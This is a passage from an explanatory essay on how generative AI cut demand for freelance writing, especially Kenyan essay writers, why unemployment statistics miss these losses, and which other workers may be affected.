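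AI may also help people who write English as a second language. Some of the Indian and Indonesian freelancers whom Natarajan and colleagues interviewed used AI translators to deal with foreign clients. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analyzes 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot between April and September 2024. People in poorer countries used it more for schooling and paid work, and less for leisure, than people in richer countries did. The sample leaves out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it describes people who had already found the chatbot useful.

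Daepp and Slaughter also found that people in Africa and Asia used English far more than the languages spoken there would predict, especially where chatbots handled the local languages badly. This limits how much AI can help people who don't know English. Kenyan freelancers mostly work in English already, so they can take full advantage of the tools. But their competitors can too, and writing better English doesn't help freelancers win back clients who have stopped hiring.

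### Why official statistics miss these losses

If Kenya had 25,000 essay writers, the top of the most plausible range, and all of them became unemployed, the unemployment rate in its workforce of about 20 million would rise by roughly 0.1 percentage points. A household survey would struggle to detect such a small change, and nobody could tell from the rate whether AI had caused it.

Most of these writers would not count as unemployed, because under the international definition a person is employed if they worked for pay or profit for at least one hour in the survey week. At $6 a page, a writer whose orders fall from 40 pages a month to ten earns $60 instead of $240, but still counts as employed.

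*Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, a cross-country study from Ashoka University in India, concludes that researchers can't detect the short-run effects of language models from national unemployment rates. It also finds signs that unemployment in the more exposed countries was already following a different path before 2018. Differences between those countries and others after ChatGPT's release could therefore reflect an older trend rather than an effect of AI.

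Many surveys don't ask about online work. Natarajan and colleagues describe this work as largely invisible, because statisticians may record the same freelancer as self-employed, an independent contractor or a day labourer. But Singapore counted gig workers in its 2023 labour force survey, and Australia has added a category for people who work through digital platforms.

Both countries' records can also miss the loss of cross-border work. When an American business stops buying articles from a writer in Mombasa, American payroll data don't change, because the writer was never on the payroll, and Kenyan payroll data don't change either. Records of money arriving from abroad would show some of the loss, but many essay writers received their pay from a Kenyan account owner, so that pay would look like a payment between two Kenyans.

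Freelancers may seem to have lost work before employees partly because data on them is available sooner. Researchers could count freelance job posts within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but they usually have to wait longer for employment records. This delay probably doesn't explain most of the difference, since payroll records up to June 2026 still show no clear loss among experienced American workers.

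### How far Kenya's case applies elsewhere

Kenya's essay writers were unusually exposed because they had several disadvantages that few other groups had together. They wrote short pieces of text, which was among the first kinds of work to bring in less income. Their customers were students, who could use a chatbot without anyone's permission. Many of the writers also had no ratings of their own and no experience they could mention to an employer.

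People who write blog posts or product descriptions for foreign businesses suffered some of these losses. Platform data also show that demand for their work fell, so the Kenyan writers' experience is probably a reasonable guide to what happened to similar writers in the Philippines or Bangladesh. It may also apply to freelance writers in the United States, who sold the same kind of work to the same clients at higher prices.

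Freelancers with longer contracts may lose work more slowly, because a client who wants to replace them has to end an existing relationship. Natarajan and colleagues found that the Indian freelancers they interviewed often worked on retainer, for a regular monthly payment, while the Indonesians more often worked project by project. But the researchers interviewed only a few freelancers, and a retainer is still much easier to end than a job.

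Outsourcing employees are between freelancers and ordinary staff. A customer-service worker in Nairobi has an employer and a monthly wage, but that employer depends on contracts with foreign companies. If a foreign company replaces the service with AI, hundreds of people could lose their jobs when a single contract ends. Outsourcing employees might therefore keep their income longer than freelancers and then lose all of it at once. The studies of freelance platforms can't test this because they don't cover outsourcing firms.

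Kenya's essay trade is a much weaker guide to jobs that serve the local economy. AI can't replace a clerk at a Kenyan bank until the bank adopts it, and the timing depends on the bank's software, budget and managers. Kenyan banks also pay clerks far less than American banks do, so they would save less by replacing them. Gmyrek and colleagues worry about these clerical jobs, but so far their concern is based on what AI could do, not on measured job losses.
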